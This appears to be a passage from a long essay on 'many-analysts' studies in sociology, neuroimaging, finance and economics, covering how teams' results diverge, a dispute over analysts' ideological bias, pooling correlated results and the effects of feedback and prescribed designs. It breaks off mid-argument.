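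In another letter, *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023) found that 90% of the estimates lay between −0.037 and 0.037. The estimates are standardized, so at either limit a rise of one standard deviation in immigration is associated with a change of 0.037 standard deviations in support for social policy. The "massive variation" that Breznau and colleagues had reported was mostly variation in whether very small effects were statistically significant.

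The organisers largely agreed. In *Reply to Mathur et al*, Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke (2023) write that they should have paid more attention to effect sizes and ask readers to bear this in mind. They add that the teams had also relied on statistical significance. The share of a team's models that were significant explained 25% of the variation in conclusions, far more than anything else the organisers had measured. Some teams concluded from a significant but tiny effect that immigration reduces support for social policy.

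Nearly all the teams' estimates indicate that immigration does not have a large effect on support for social policy. The teams still split on whether the hypothesis is true, because the question did not say how large an effect would have to be. Engzell notes that most of the results fall in a narrow range around zero and that the study could count as a successful replication of Brady and Finnigan's null finding. Breznau and Rinke reply that replication was never its purpose. The shared null result is still some evidence of agreement, but the agreement may have a cause besides the data, since every team had just reproduced a study with a null finding and may have based its own models on that study.

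In 2024, Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl, the Munich sociologists who had reanalysed the red-card data, drew on the growing number of such studies to propose a better design. According to Quantitative Social Research's *New Publication*, they recommend that organisers define which type of uncertainty they want to measure, because differing results are not always a sign of a problem. Organisers should also follow established research procedures, combine the results with proper meta-analytic methods, double-check all the data processing and report every step. Auspurg and Brüderl worry that studies which exaggerate the uncertainty of science will damage public trust in it.

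The immigration study meets some of these standards, since the organisers checked the code and published it. It falls short on defining uncertainty, because its 1,253 estimates mix differences between survey questions, each team's own robustness checks and differences of judgement between teams. Only the differences of judgement show what would have happened if someone else had done the work. Ordinary papers rarely go through such a code check, so a study that removes coding errors will understate how much those errors can make published results differ.

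### Did the analysts' politics affect their results?

Before the teams saw any data, the organisers asked each researcher to rate, from 0 to 6, whether immigration laws should be tougher (0) or more relaxed (6). Nearly half chose 5 or 6, 7.7% chose 1 or 2, and nobody chose 0. The 2022 article found no significant association between these attitudes and the results. George Borjas, an economist at Harvard, and Nate Breznau, who had led the original study, came to the opposite conclusion from the same data.

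Borjas and Breznau counted a team as pro-immigration if more than half its members had chosen 5 or 6. One member at 1 or 2 was usually enough to make a team anti-immigration. This gave 31 pro-immigration teams, 9 anti-immigration teams and 31 moderate ones. Teams tended to find that immigration raised support for social programmes if they favoured it and lowered support if they opposed it. After adjusting for discipline, statistical skill, experience and team size, the pro-immigration teams' estimates were on average 0.085 higher than the anti-immigration teams', with a standard error of 0.031. Borjas and Breznau calculate that this is equivalent to moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of the adjusted estimates.

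They trace most of the gap to five choices:

- whether to combine the survey questions into one measure
- whether to use the stock or the flow of immigrants
- whether to model variation between country-years
- whether to include all the countries
- whether to include the 2016 survey

The teams combined these choices in 58 ways. Borjas and Breznau gave each combination an "expected" estimate, the average of all the estimates teams obtained with it. The gap in expected estimates between pro- and anti-immigration teams was 0.058, or 68% of 0.085. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest expected estimates, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the highest.

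The 68% is probably too high. If only anti-immigration teams used a combination, its expected estimate is the average of their results, which also reflects anything else those teams did differently. With 58 combinations and 71 teams, this must happen often. A fairer test would calculate each team's expected estimate from other teams' models, or run all 58 combinations on the data in one standard way.

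Borjas and Breznau argue that the 2022 regression missed the effect because it adjusted for the teams' design choices. If politics affects results through those choices, then comparing only teams that made the same choices hides the effect. This is like testing whether training makes runners faster by comparing runners who are equally fit. The argument is sound, but it doesn't fully explain why the conclusion changed. The 2022 article also reported simple correlations between attitudes and each team's average estimate, without adjusting for design, and those were not significant either.

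The *Supplementary Materials* that Borjas and Breznau published with the paper suggest that another adjustment made the difference:

| What the comparison adjusts for | Gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams (standard error) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 (0.03) |
| Discipline only | 0.10 (0.04) |
| Discipline, skill, experience and team size | 0.085 (0.031) |
| The same, using only the lead researcher's discipline | 0.068 (0.028) |
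| The same, using every combination of disciplines | 0.080 (0.032) |

The unadjusted gap is not significant even at the 10% level, but it roughly doubles when the comparison adjusts for discipline. This could happen if, for example, one discipline attracted people who favour immigration but also taught methods that give lower estimates. The two tendencies would cancel out across all the teams, and the link with politics would appear only among researchers with similar training. Borjas and Breznau argue that training may shape both politics and methods, but they don't show that it works in this direction.

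### The dispute over four teams

In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) reproduced the numbers but rejected the conclusion. They report that the association depends on a coding error that effectively excluded four teams and their 80 estimates, all of which contradicted it. When they corrected the error, the association was no longer significant. It also disappeared when they constructed the outcome and weighted the estimates as the 2022 article had.

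The commentary *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* explains why the four teams did not influence the estimated effect of ideology. The regression adjusts for discipline by giving each category of team its own baseline. When a category contains only one team, the baseline fits that team's average exactly, whatever its politics, so the team contributes nothing to the estimate. The 80 affected estimates remain in the dataset and in the reported total of 1,253, which makes the loss easy to overlook.

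Borjas and Breznau (2026) call the claim of a coding error "simply false" in their rejoinder, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, and see no reason to correct their conclusions. They note that the original paper had already acknowledged the small sample. "Error" does seem too strong a word, since the supplement describes the discipline categories openly and other researchers might have chosen them too. But a choice that removes the influence of four of 71 teams can distort a result as much as a mistake can, especially when only nine teams are on one side of the comparison. The best evidence for Borjas and Breznau is the table row that uses only the lead researcher's discipline. It has far fewer categories, so fewer teams should be the only one in their category, and the gap is still 0.068 and significant.

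Both sides also ran large sets of alternative models, with nearly opposite results. Borjas and Breznau estimated 883 versions and found an ideology effect in 88.2% of them, at the lenient 10% significance level. Auspurg and Brüderl estimated 84 and found no significant effect in 81. The other three were the original specification and two close variants. As in any multiverse analysis, the results depend on which models the researchers chose to run. Most of the 883 kept the outcome and weighting that Auspurg and Brüderl dispute, while the 81 were chosen to avoid them.

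Mathur and colleagues found that 90% of the estimates were within 0.037 of zero, but in the 2026 paper a tenth are −0.071 or lower and another tenth are 0.052 or higher. Both papers describe the same 1,253 models, so they must have scaled or weighted the estimates differently. Borjas and Breznau interpret −0.071 as a fall of seven percentage points in support for social programmes for each additional percentage point of immigrants. About 80% of respondents supported such programmes in 2006. If the effect were linear, a ten-point rise in the immigrant share would reduce that to about 9%, which is hard to believe. The most extreme estimates therefore deserve the least trust, and the political differences are also largest among them.

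The exchange became personal in places. In a preprint of the rejoinder, Breznau and Borjas (2026) see a sign of bias in the fact that Auspurg and Brüderl have rechecked more than ten studies and found none of them robust. But researchers tend to recheck studies they already doubt, so even fair critics would probably have a one-sided record. That record also has no bearing on whether four teams dropped out of the regression.

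The evidence that politics shifted the average estimate is weak. It depends on adjusting for discipline, on how that adjustment treats four teams, and on a new way of calculating the outcome. Still, nine anti-immigration teams are too few to rule out a real effect. It is also not obvious which direction a political bias would take. A reader of the commentary pointed out that some libertarians favour immigration because they expect it to weaken support for the welfare state.

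A narrower finding holds up better. Pro-immigration teams were less likely than all other teams to report a large, significant negative effect. The difference was 12 percentage points (standard error 4) before any adjustment, so the discipline categories cannot have produced it. It still relies on the disputed outcome and weighting, and it is one of several comparisons in an analysis that Borjas and Breznau call exploratory. Another study would have to confirm it, ideally one that recruits more researchers who oppose immigration and keeps participants' answers from the organisers. The organisers of this study could see each participant's answers, which may have led some to hide their views.

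Peer reviewers, who saw descriptions of the models but no results, rated the moderate teams' models highest. Average ratings were 0.35 standard deviations above the mean for moderate teams, 0.03 above it for anti-immigration teams and 0.33 below it for pro-immigration teams. Borjas and Breznau suggest that people with strong views chose weaker designs, but acknowledge that reviewers may have preferred conventional models. The anti-immigration teams had the lowest average estimate but middling ratings, so the ratings don't follow the estimates closely.

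What the analysts expected to find was almost unrelated to what they wanted (a correlation of −0.08). More than half the researchers believed beforehand that immigration somewhat reduces support for social policy, but that belief had no significant effect on the size of their estimates. The referees study had similarly found only a weak link between early beliefs and results. If anything, teams that expected a negative effect were slightly less likely to report a large one.

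## Seventy teams and one brain-imaging dataset

The teams in the red-card and immigration studies started from tables of data that were nearly ready for a regression. Brain scans need much more processing before anyone can test a hypothesis on them, which gives analysts more chances to diverge. Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, gave 70 teams the same scans and nine yes-or-no hypotheses. On average across the hypotheses, a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority. But most teams found similar patterns of activity across the brain, so their results differed less than their yes-or-no answers suggested.

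The scans used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity and divides the brain into small cubes called voxels. The standard template has more than 200,000 voxels. While in the scanner, 108 people accepted or rejected gambles that offered an even chance of winning one sum or losing another. For half the participants, possible losses were half the size of possible gains. For the rest, gains and losses came from the same range. Researchers had disagreed about whether a possible loss lowers activity in regions that respond to gains or raises it in regions linked to negative emotion, such as the amygdala.

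All but one of the teams had published fMRI research. The organisers gave them up to 100 days and told them to work as they would in their own laboratories. For each hypothesis, a team submitted its answer and two brain maps. The full map gave a test statistic for every voxel, and the thresholded map kept only the voxels that passed the team's significance cut-off.

| Hypothesis | Possible losses | Teams answering yes | Team members' forecast | Outsiders' forecast |
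|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Larger gains raise activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex | Half the gains | 37.1% | 81.4% | 72.7% |
| 2. The same | Same range | 21.4% | 75.3% | 73.0% |
| 3. Larger gains raise activity in the ventral striatum | Half the gains | 22.9% | 74.3% | 88.1% |
| 4. The same | Same range | 32.9% | 78.9% | 88.2% |
| 5. Larger losses lower activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex | Half the gains | 84.3% | 95.2% | 68.6% |
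| 6. The same | Same range | 32.9% | 80.5% | 68.5% |
| 7. Larger losses raise activity in the amygdala | Half the gains | 5.7% | 7.3% | 56.3% |
| 8. The same | Same range | 5.7% | 27.4% | 58.4% |
| 9. The amygdala responds more to losses in the same-range group | Both | 5.7% | 18.8% | 47.6% |

On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority on a hypothesis, where 50% would be an even split. The share of conflicting pairs better shows how likely a second team was to contradict the first. Two teams picked at random gave opposite answers about 30% of the time, ranging from 11% for the amygdala hypotheses to 47% for hypothesis 1. The teams had expected more agreement. When asked to rate from 1 to 10 how similar their result would be to other teams' results, the median team chose 7 or 8 for every hypothesis.

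### Which choices went with a yes

No two teams used the same sequence of steps. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues found that the strongest predictor of a yes answer was the smoothness of a team's maps, meaning how gradually the values change from one voxel to the next. Teams with smoother maps answered yes more often. Analysts often blur scans to reduce noise, but the amount of deliberate blurring did not predict the answers, so other steps must have contributed. One may be the correction for head movement, since teams that included it in their models had less smooth maps.

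Software seemed to matter too. The odds of a yes were 6.7 times as high for teams using the package FSL as for teams using its main rival, SPM. Results were also linked to how teams corrected for testing so many voxels. But when the organisers repeatedly resampled the teams as a check, only the link with smoothness appeared consistently. Smoothness added 0.04 to a measure of explained variation, compared with 0.35 for the hypothesis being tested. As in the immigration study, the recorded choices explained little of the disagreement.

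### Similar maps, opposite answers

The teams' thresholded maps overlapped very little. Of the voxels that at least one of two teams marked as active, both teams typically marked between 0% and 6%, depending on the hypothesis. Some teams marked no voxels and others marked tens of thousands.

The full maps were much more alike. For hypothesis 1, 50 of the 64 teams with usable maps formed a cluster in which the average correlation between two maps was 0.67. Yet the teams in that cluster were as divided as the whole group, with 38% answering yes and the rest no.

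For example, suppose two teams test hypothesis 1 and answer yes if any voxel in the region has a z-score (an estimate divided by its standard error) above 3.1. Team A's highest value is 3.2 and Team B's is 3.0, so Team A says yes and Team B says no, even though their evidence is nearly identical. Team B would have said yes if it had used a cut-off of 2.9, or if it had drawn the region slightly larger and included a neighbouring voxel with a value of 3.2.

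How often teams disagree therefore depends on how close the evidence lies to the cut-off. Suppose the teams' highest values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. If their average equals the cut-off of 3.1, half the teams say yes. If the average is 4.1, about 98% do, although the values are just as spread out. The same arithmetic applies to any pass-or-fail verdict, including one on the safety of an AI model.

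Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues tested whether the teams disagreed because they used different cut-offs and region boundaries. They applied one cut-off and one definition of each region to every team's full map, and the results varied about as much as before. By their figures for the more lenient of two cut-offs, an average of about 19% of teams were still in the minority. The common rule did change the majority answer for hypothesis 1, where the share of teams with a positive result rose from 37% to 73%, and for hypothesis 6, where it rose from 33% to 56%. A shared cut-off can't make teams agree if their statistics differ in strength and many fall near the cut-off.

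The teams' statistics did differ in strength, which a correlation does not measure. Two maps correlate perfectly even if every value in one is twice the corresponding value in the other. At many voxels, the variance between teams was several times what the organisers would have expected between different datasets.

Some of the maps also had different patterns. For hypothesis 6, 17% of the teams in a cluster of 47 with similar maps answered yes, compared with 83% in another cluster of 12, so many of the conflicting answers reflected conflicting maps. For hypotheses 1 and 3, seven teams had maps that were roughly the opposite of the majority's. Four of those teams had used models that failed to separate the response to larger gains from the brain's general response to the task, which is a mistake rather than a defensible choice.

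In *Go Figure* (2025), Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues compared nine teams' maps for hypothesis 1 and found that they differed mainly in statistical strength, and much less in the direction or location of the activity. An earlier poster, *Highlight Results, Don't Hide Them* (2023), reports the same pattern across all the hypotheses, apart from a few outliers. Taylor and colleagues argue that readers have drawn the wrong lesson from the seventy-team study, because the apparent disagreement comes mainly from the habit of blanking out everything below the cut-off. They recommend showing the weaker results in fainter colours.

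Their own test with the same scans supports the recommendation. They kept the analysis fixed and removed participants one at a time from a group of 47. Removing one person reduced the number of significant clusters by 25% in one case and increased it by 18% in another, while the full, unthresholded maps barely changed. A thresholded map is therefore unstable even when one team repeats the same analysis.

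But similar maps of the whole brain don't guarantee similar evidence about a hypothesis. The correlations cover more than 110,000 voxels, whereas the organisers' standard definition of the ventral striatum contains 173, so two teams could agree almost everywhere and still differ there. The organisers also required only test statistics, not estimates of how much activity changed, so we can't tell how much the teams disagreed about the size of the effects.

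### What researchers expected

Before releasing the results, the organisers ran two prediction markets, one for 83 members of the analysis teams and one for 65 outsiders. Traders received tokens worth $50 and bet on the share of teams that would answer yes to each hypothesis. They earned more when their bets were more accurate.

Both groups expected far too many positive results. On average, team members predicted that 60% of teams would report a positive result and outsiders predicted 69%, but the actual average was 28%. On hypotheses 1 to 4 and 6, team members expected about three-quarters or more of the teams to say yes, but most said no. Only one of the 18 forecasts, the team members' 7.3% for hypothesis 7, fell within the margin of error of the true share.

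Team members ranked the hypotheses almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.96 between their forecasts and the results. The outsiders' correlation was 0.55, which is not significant with nine hypotheses. Having analysed the data probably helped the team members, since they tended to bet in line with their own team's findings. The outsiders' forecasts for hypotheses 7 and 8 deserve less weight, because the trading screen showed incorrect descriptions of both for the first four of the ten days.

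### Thirty-eight teams and a different scanner

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) measures blood oxygen by shining light into the head. It is cheaper and more portable than fMRI but has fewer standard methods. For *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, Yücel, Luke and colleagues (2025) gave 38 teams two fNIRS datasets. One came from people listening to speech, noise and silence, and the teams used it to test seven hypotheses about the group as a whole. The other came from ten people tapping their fingers, and the teams used it to test four hypotheses about each person separately.

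At least 80% of the teams agreed on five of the seven group hypotheses. 81% found that speech activates the left auditory cortex, and 80% rejected the idea that silence activates the visual area at the back of the brain. Both answers match earlier research. Earlier research also strongly supports the hypothesis that speech activates the left auditory cortex more than noise does, but only 58% of the teams confirmed it.

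Yücel and colleagues sum up the group results as agreement among nearly 80% of teams and consider this encouraging. The majority in the fMRI study also averaged 80%, but its organisers presented that as proof that analytic choices have a major effect.

For the individual participants, signal quality made a clear difference. Yücel and colleagues split the ten people into six with a strong signal and four with a weak one. For the hypothesis that two seconds of tapping with the left hand activates the opposite side of the motor cortex, the average share of teams saying yes was 52% with a strong signal and 31% with a weak one. The researchers call this higher agreement, by which they mean agreement with the answer that earlier research supports. Teams can also agree on the other answer, since if 31% say yes, 69% say no. These averages therefore can't show whether better data brought the teams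 closer to one another.

The evidence on experience is also indirect. Teams that were more confident in their analysis skills gave the expected answers more often, with 90% of them detecting the response to speech, compared with 60% of less confident teams. Their answers to the group hypotheses were also more alike, with a similarity index of 0.61, compared with 0.50 for less confident teams. The significance test for that difference treats every pair of teams as a separate observation, although each team belongs to many pairs, so it overstates the certainty. In the answers about individual participants, confidence made no significant difference. Confidence correlated only moderately with years of fNIRS experience (0.36). Experience may well help, though measures of expertise explained little in the red-card and immigration studies.

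Yücel and colleagues tested the main analysis steps for links to each of the 47 outcomes (seven for the group and four for each of ten people), and no link remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. They also warn that consistent answers may not be accurate, and suggest using artificial data with a known answer to find out which methods work.

### Pooling results that share a dataset

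If the full maps contain more agreement than the answers do, an obvious next step is to combine them. A common way to pool z-scores, Stouffer's method, takes the average and divides it by the standard deviation that the average would have if there were no effect. For K independent results, that standard deviation is √(1/K):

pooled z = average z / √(1/K)

Teams that analyse one dataset share most of their sampling error, so averaging their results removes much less noise than the formula assumes. Lefort-Besnard and colleagues replace the denominator with one that takes account of the correlations between teams:

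pooled z = average z / √(S/K²)

Here S is the sum of all the entries in a table of each team's correlation with every other team, including a 1 for each team's correlation with itself. If the teams are independent, S equals K and the two formulas are the same.

Suppose 20 teams have an average z-score of 1.0 at some voxel, and any two teams' results have a correlation of 0.8. Stouffer's method divides that average by 0.22 and gives 4.5, which looks like very strong evidence. In the corrected formula, S is 20 + 380 × 0.8 = 324, so the denominator is 0.9 and the pooled z-score is 1.1, which is not significant. If there were no effect, the uncorrected method would still produce a significant result about a third of the time in a one-sided test at the 5% level. Lefort-Besnard and colleagues found similarly inflated false positive rates in simulations, while the corrected method's rate stayed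 close to 5%.

The correlations between teams' results are easy to estimate from brain maps, because each team supplies a value for every voxel. The corrected version of Stouffer's method assumes that these correlations are the same throughout the brain. That was only roughly true of the fMRI teams' maps, but when Lefort-Besnard and colleagues calculated the correlations separately for each region, the method gave similar results in most regions.

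Pooling can give a different answer from a vote because it uses the strength of each team's evidence. If all 20 teams had a z-score of 2.9, each would miss a cut-off of 3.1, but the corrected pooled value would be 3.2. When the organisers of the fMRI study pooled the full maps, with their own adjustment for the shared data, they found support for hypotheses 2, 4, 5 and 6, although most teams had said no to three of those four. Pooling still can't remove an error that all the teams share.

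Ten nearly identical analyses add little more information than one, so besides weighting all teams equally, Lefort-Besnard and colleagues tried a method that gives less weight to teams whose results closely resemble others'. In theory, it is the most precise option. They applied both methods to 55 of the fMRI teams' maps for hypothesis 1. With equal weights, 9% of voxels were significant, compared with 48% under the second method and 60% under a variant of it. Most of the extra voxels came from the teams whose maps ran opposite to the majority's. The second method gave these maps more weight because they differed from the others, although the organisers had traced most of the reversed maps to faulty models. Lefort-Besnard and colleagues recommend equal weights as the default. On another dataset, which a single laboratory had analysed in 24 similar ways, all their methods gave nearly the same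 result.

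## Finance and economics teams that repeated their analyses in stages

In the red-card, immigration and brain-imaging studies, researchers looked for the causes of disagreement mainly by comparing teams that had made different choices. Two other projects tested more directly what reduces disagreement by having the same teams repeat their work under changed conditions. In a finance experiment, 164 teams revised their results after receiving comments and reading the best papers. In an economics project, 146 teams estimated the effect of one policy three times, with less freedom each time.

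### The nonstandard error

Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Nonstandard Errors*, gave the finance teams 720 million trade records from 2002 to 2018 for futures on the EuroStoxx 50, an index of large companies in the euro area. Each team estimated the average yearly percentage change in six features of this market, and chose its own way to measure them. Some features were abstract, such as market efficiency. This is the extent to which prices follow a random walk, in which past movements don't help to predict the next one. Others, such as clients' share of trading volume, seemed simple to calculate.

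Estimates differ partly because there is no standard way to analyse such data, so Menkveld and colleagues call the resulting uncertainty the nonstandard error. They define it as the interquartile range of the teams' estimates, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles:

nonstandard error = Q₀.₇₅ − Q₀.₂₅

"Nonstandard Errors" measures the spread of the teams' results by the interquartile range, because a few extreme results would have dominated the standard deviation. One team reported that market efficiency had risen by 74,491% a year, which pushed the standard deviation for that question above 5,800 percentage points. Extreme values also distort the mean standard error, so the table below uses the median. In a normal distribution, the interquartile range is 1.35 standard deviations, so a nonstandard error is best compared with 1.35 times the standard error.

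| Yearly change in | Median estimate (%) | Nonstandard error | Median standard error | 1.35 × standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −1.1 | 6.7 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Realized bid-ask spread (a measure of trading costs) | 0.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 6.8 |
| Clients' share of volume | −3.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Realized spread on client orders | 0.1 | 5.9 | 4.4 | 5.9 |
| Market orders' share of client orders | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
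| Clients' trading revenue | 0.0 | 21.4 | 9.7 | 13.1 |

The nonstandard error is about twice the benchmark on the market efficiency question, close to it on the two spread questions, and well below it on the two share questions. Menkveld and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of uncertainty are similar in size, which is true on average across the six questions.

The nonstandard error can include sampling error that the teams don't share, as well as differences in analysts' judgement. To estimate how much sampling error the teams do share, Menkveld and colleagues had each team fill in a questionnaire about its main choices after the experiment. They then rebuilt simplified versions of the analyses and ran them on 1,000 resampled datasets. The average correlation between two teams' test statistics was only 0.02 to 0.22, depending on the question. A team that compares price movements over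 seconds and minutes uses very different information from the same file than a team that compares days and months. These correlations are approximate, since the rebuilt analyses predicted the teams' actual estimates poorly, but they suggest that teams analysing the same dataset sometimes share little sampling error.

Sampling error does not explain all the disagreement. Even after a strict correction for the number of tests, between 11 and 38 teams per question had estimates significantly different from the median. That count relies on the teams' own standard errors, some of which may be too small.

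### Choices that moved the estimates

The rebuilt analyses also showed which choices mattered most. Two of the most influential were the statistical model and whether a team worked with daily, monthly or yearly figures. About 60% of the teams averaged percentage changes from one period to the next. This is risky with daily data, because percentage changes don't cancel out. If a measure halves one day and doubles the next, it is back where it started, but its average daily change is +25%. Over 250 trading days, that becomes a trend of more than 6,000% a year. In the rebuilt analyses of market efficiency, the method gave a median of −23,000% a year with daily figures, −200% with monthly figures and −4.56% with yearly figures. (The sign is presumably negative because a spurious rise in a measure of inefficiency counts as a fall in efficiency.)

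For clients' trading revenue, the most influential choice was which sign to give a percentage change when revenue is negative, and many teams may not have noticed they were making it. If clients lose €100 one year and €110 the next, the change is +10% if the analyst is describing the size of the loss and −10% if the analyst is describing the direction in which revenue moved. In the questionnaire, 21% of the teams chose the first convention and 79% the second.

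Findings on market efficiency varied with time scale. Almost all the analyses that compared very short periods, such as seconds and minutes, found that efficiency had declined. About half of those that compared days with months found an increase. These teams were arguably estimating different quantities, since a market can become less efficient from minute to minute and more efficient from month to month.

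Menkveld and colleagues describe the variation as "erratic as opposed to erroneous", because there is no single right way to analyse the data. That fits the choice between minutes and months, but it is less convincing for an annual fall of 23,000%, which comes from a known problem with averaging percentages. So some of the spread came from mistakes that a colleague could point out.

A precise question reduced the disagreement but did not remove it. Clients' share of volume was the most clearly defined of the six quantities, and its nonstandard error was still 1.2 percentage points around a median of −3.3%. Teams could, for example, count volume in contracts or in euros, and 30% chose euros.

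### Team quality, reproducible code and expectations

Menkveld and colleagues measured each team's quality by combining its publications in top journals, experience in the field, experience with large datasets, seniority and size. A certification agency called Cascad reran every team's code and scored how well it reproduced the reported results. Thirty-four experienced researchers from outside the teams rated the papers. The next table shows how the spread changed with a one-standard-deviation increase in each measure. The interdecile range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so it is more sensitive to unusual estimates.

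| One standard deviation more of | Change in interquartile range | Change in interdecile range |
|---|---|---|
| Team quality | +2.8% | −11.9% |
| Reproducibility of the code | −25.0% | −13.3% |
| Peer rating | −33.3% | −17.9% |

Better teams were less likely to report extreme estimates, but the middle half of their results was no closer together. The overall figure combines opposite tendencies, since teams with a senior academic agreed more and teams with publications in top journals agreed less. Menkveld and colleagues suggest that well-published researchers may use more inventive methods or leave more of the work to assistants.

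As in the red-card study, reviewers who saw the results may have marked a paper down because its answer was unusual. Cascad's score avoids this problem because it depends on whether the code produces the reported numbers, however unusual they are. The link with reproducible code is therefore better evidence that careful work reduces the spread. It doesn't prove that care is the cause, because careful teams may differ from others in many ways.

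Most teams underestimated how much they would disagree. The organisers asked them to predict the standard deviation of the estimates for each question. A randomly chosen fifth of the teams would each receive $300 if one of their predictions, also chosen at random, was within 50% of the true value. On average, the predictions were 71.7% too low. Teams could not be expected to foresee an estimate as extreme as 74,491%, and Menkveld and colleagues acknowledge that they should also have asked about the interquartile range. But even with the most extreme 5% of estimates removed, at least three-quarters of the teams had predicted too little spread on five of the six questions. The exception was clients' share of volume, where the average prediction was only 9% too low.

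### Comments, then the five best papers

The teams reported their results four times between January and June 2021, first after working alone. Each team then received comments from two of the evaluators and could revise its analysis. Next, every team received the five highest-rated papers, without the authors' names, and could revise again. Finally, teams could report whatever estimates they now believed, even without code to produce them, so a team that preferred another team's method but couldn't program it could adopt that team's result.

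By the final reports, the interquartile range had fallen by 47.2% and the interdecile range by 68.2%. Averaged over the six questions, the regression estimates imply that the interquartile range fell from 7.2 percentage points to about 6.3 after the comments, 4.5 after the best papers and 3.8 in the final reports. About half of this narrowing followed the release of the best papers, whereas more than half of the fall in the interdecile range came right after the comments. Perhaps reviewers caught gross mistakes and the best papers drew ordinary estimates together. However, most of the stage-to-stage changes were not statistically significant, so only the overall decline is well established.

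Menkveld and colleagues credit the decline to peer feedback, but they had no comparison group that revised its work without feedback. The experiment therefore can't show how much teams would have improved just by returning to their analysis a few weeks later.

### One policy, three rounds

The economics project grew out of a small trial. In *The influence of hidden researcher decisions in applied microeconomics*, Huntington-Klein, Arenas and colleagues (2021) asked seven researchers to replicate each of two published studies from raw public data. No two researchers had the same sample size, and in one study they disagreed on whether the effect was positive or negative. Many of their decisions about preparing the data would probably never have appeared in a published article.

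In the larger project, reported in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Huntington-Klein, Pörtner and colleagues, 2025), teams studied Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), a 2012 US policy that gave some undocumented immigrants who had arrived as children temporary permission to work and protection from deportation. All the teams used the American Community Survey, a large annual household survey, to estimate how eligibility affected the probability of working full-time among people born in Mexico.

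In the first round, the teams chose their own research design and prepared their own data. In the second, the organisers told them to compare eligible people aged 26 to 30 in June 2012 with people aged 31 to 35 who were ineligible only because of their age. For example, if the share working full-time rose by six percentage points in the younger group and two in the older group, the estimated effect would be four percentage points. In the third round, the design stayed the same, but the organisers supplied a cleaned dataset with both groups already marked.

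| Effects in percentage points | Free choice | Prescribed design | Prescribed design, cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median estimate | 3.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Interquartile range | 3.7 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| The same, giving precise estimates more weight | 3.1 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Lowest and highest estimate | −5 and 66 | −39 and 85 | −81 and 65 |
| Median standard error | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Median sample size | 179,960 | 25,414 | 17,382 |
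| Statistically significant estimates | 78% | 60% | 64% |

The prescribed design was meant to test an idea from the Munich reanalysis of the red-card data, that imprecise questions cause much of the disagreement between analysts. The interquartile range was expected to fall, but it rose slightly.

### Why the prescribed design did not narrow the spread

The main reason seems to be that most teams did not apply the design exactly. To be eligible, a person had to have arrived before turning 16, but 14% of the teams also included those who arrived at 16. Roughly a fifth failed to limit the eligible group to non-citizens in the standard way. The rules also required people to have finished high school or be military veterans, and four teams included non-veterans instead, apparently because they misread a code in the survey. The text of the paper puts the share of teams that matched the whole definition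 at 20–25%, while its breakdown by field adds up to 47 of 145 teams, or 32%. (The organisers dropped one of the 146 teams because it had misunderstood the task.)

Partial compliance can produce more disagreement than free choice when instructions move some teams to a new answer and leave the rest close to the old one. The second-round estimates had two peaks, one near the typical first-round result and another near the typical third-round result. Teams that followed the definition exactly were more likely to be near the higher peak.

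The question also changed between rounds, because the organisers had mistakenly left the education rule out of the first round's instructions and the second round restricted the eligible group to a narrow range of ages. Comparing the spread in the two rounds therefore doesn't isolate the effect of prescribing a design. The smaller samples also made each estimate less precise. If teams used somewhat different samples, this extra sampling error would have increased the spread of their results and could have hidden some increase in agreement about method.

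Supplying cleaned data reduced the interquartile range to 2.7 points, and Huntington-Klein and colleagues conclude that data cleaning is a major source of variation. The organisers' cleaning included tidying variables, dealing with missing values and working out who was eligible, the step that most teams had got wrong. The variation may therefore have come as much from the difficulty of following detailed instructions as from messy data.

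The evidence for the improvement is also limited. None of the organisers' planned tests found a significant fall in the variance of the estimates from round to round. Extreme estimates are probably the reason, since the standard deviation stayed at about 10 percentage points throughout. Even with identical cleaned data, one team reported that the policy cut full-time work by 81 percentage points. The organisers took most figures from the teams' survey answers without checking them against the code, so some extreme values may be reporting mistakes. All the teams completed the rounds in the same order, so practice could also account for part of the narrowing.

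Other differences between the teams had little effect. Across the three rounds, 435 submissions used 333 different sets of control variables, but the choice of variables hardly changed the average estimate. Teams also had no stable tendency to produce high or low estimates. A team's result in one round poorly predicted its result in the next, with correlations of 0.20 between the first two rounds and 0.08 between the last two. The two organisers, in separate analyses using quite different methods, both found that neither background nor experience predicted the results.

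### A randomized test of peer review

After each round, Huntington-Klein and colleagues randomly assigned two-thirds of the researchers to review one another's work in pairs. The rest neither gave nor received reviews and served as the comparison group that the finance experiment lacked. Peer review had no consistent effect on the spread.

Between the first and second rounds, the average gap within reviewed pairs fell from 8.8 to 5.9 points, while the gap within pairs of unreviewed researchers rose from 4.0 to 6.3. This difference was probably luck, since the reviewed pairs started farther apart and had more room to converge. After the second round, the unreviewed researchers converged more.

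These findings don't rule out an effect of feedback in the finance experiment. The economists received a review from one fellow participant, and fewer than 30 in any round submitted a revision. The finance teams received comments from two outside experts and then saw five highly rated papers. But the only randomized evidence from the two projects doesn't support the idea that ordinary peer review brings estimates closer together.

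### Towards the truth or towards one another?

Neither project had a known correct answer, so neither could measure accuracy directly. Simple arithmetic shows why a narrower spread is no substitute. Suppose that after reading the best papers, every team moves its estimate part of the way towards some shared value:

new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × shared value

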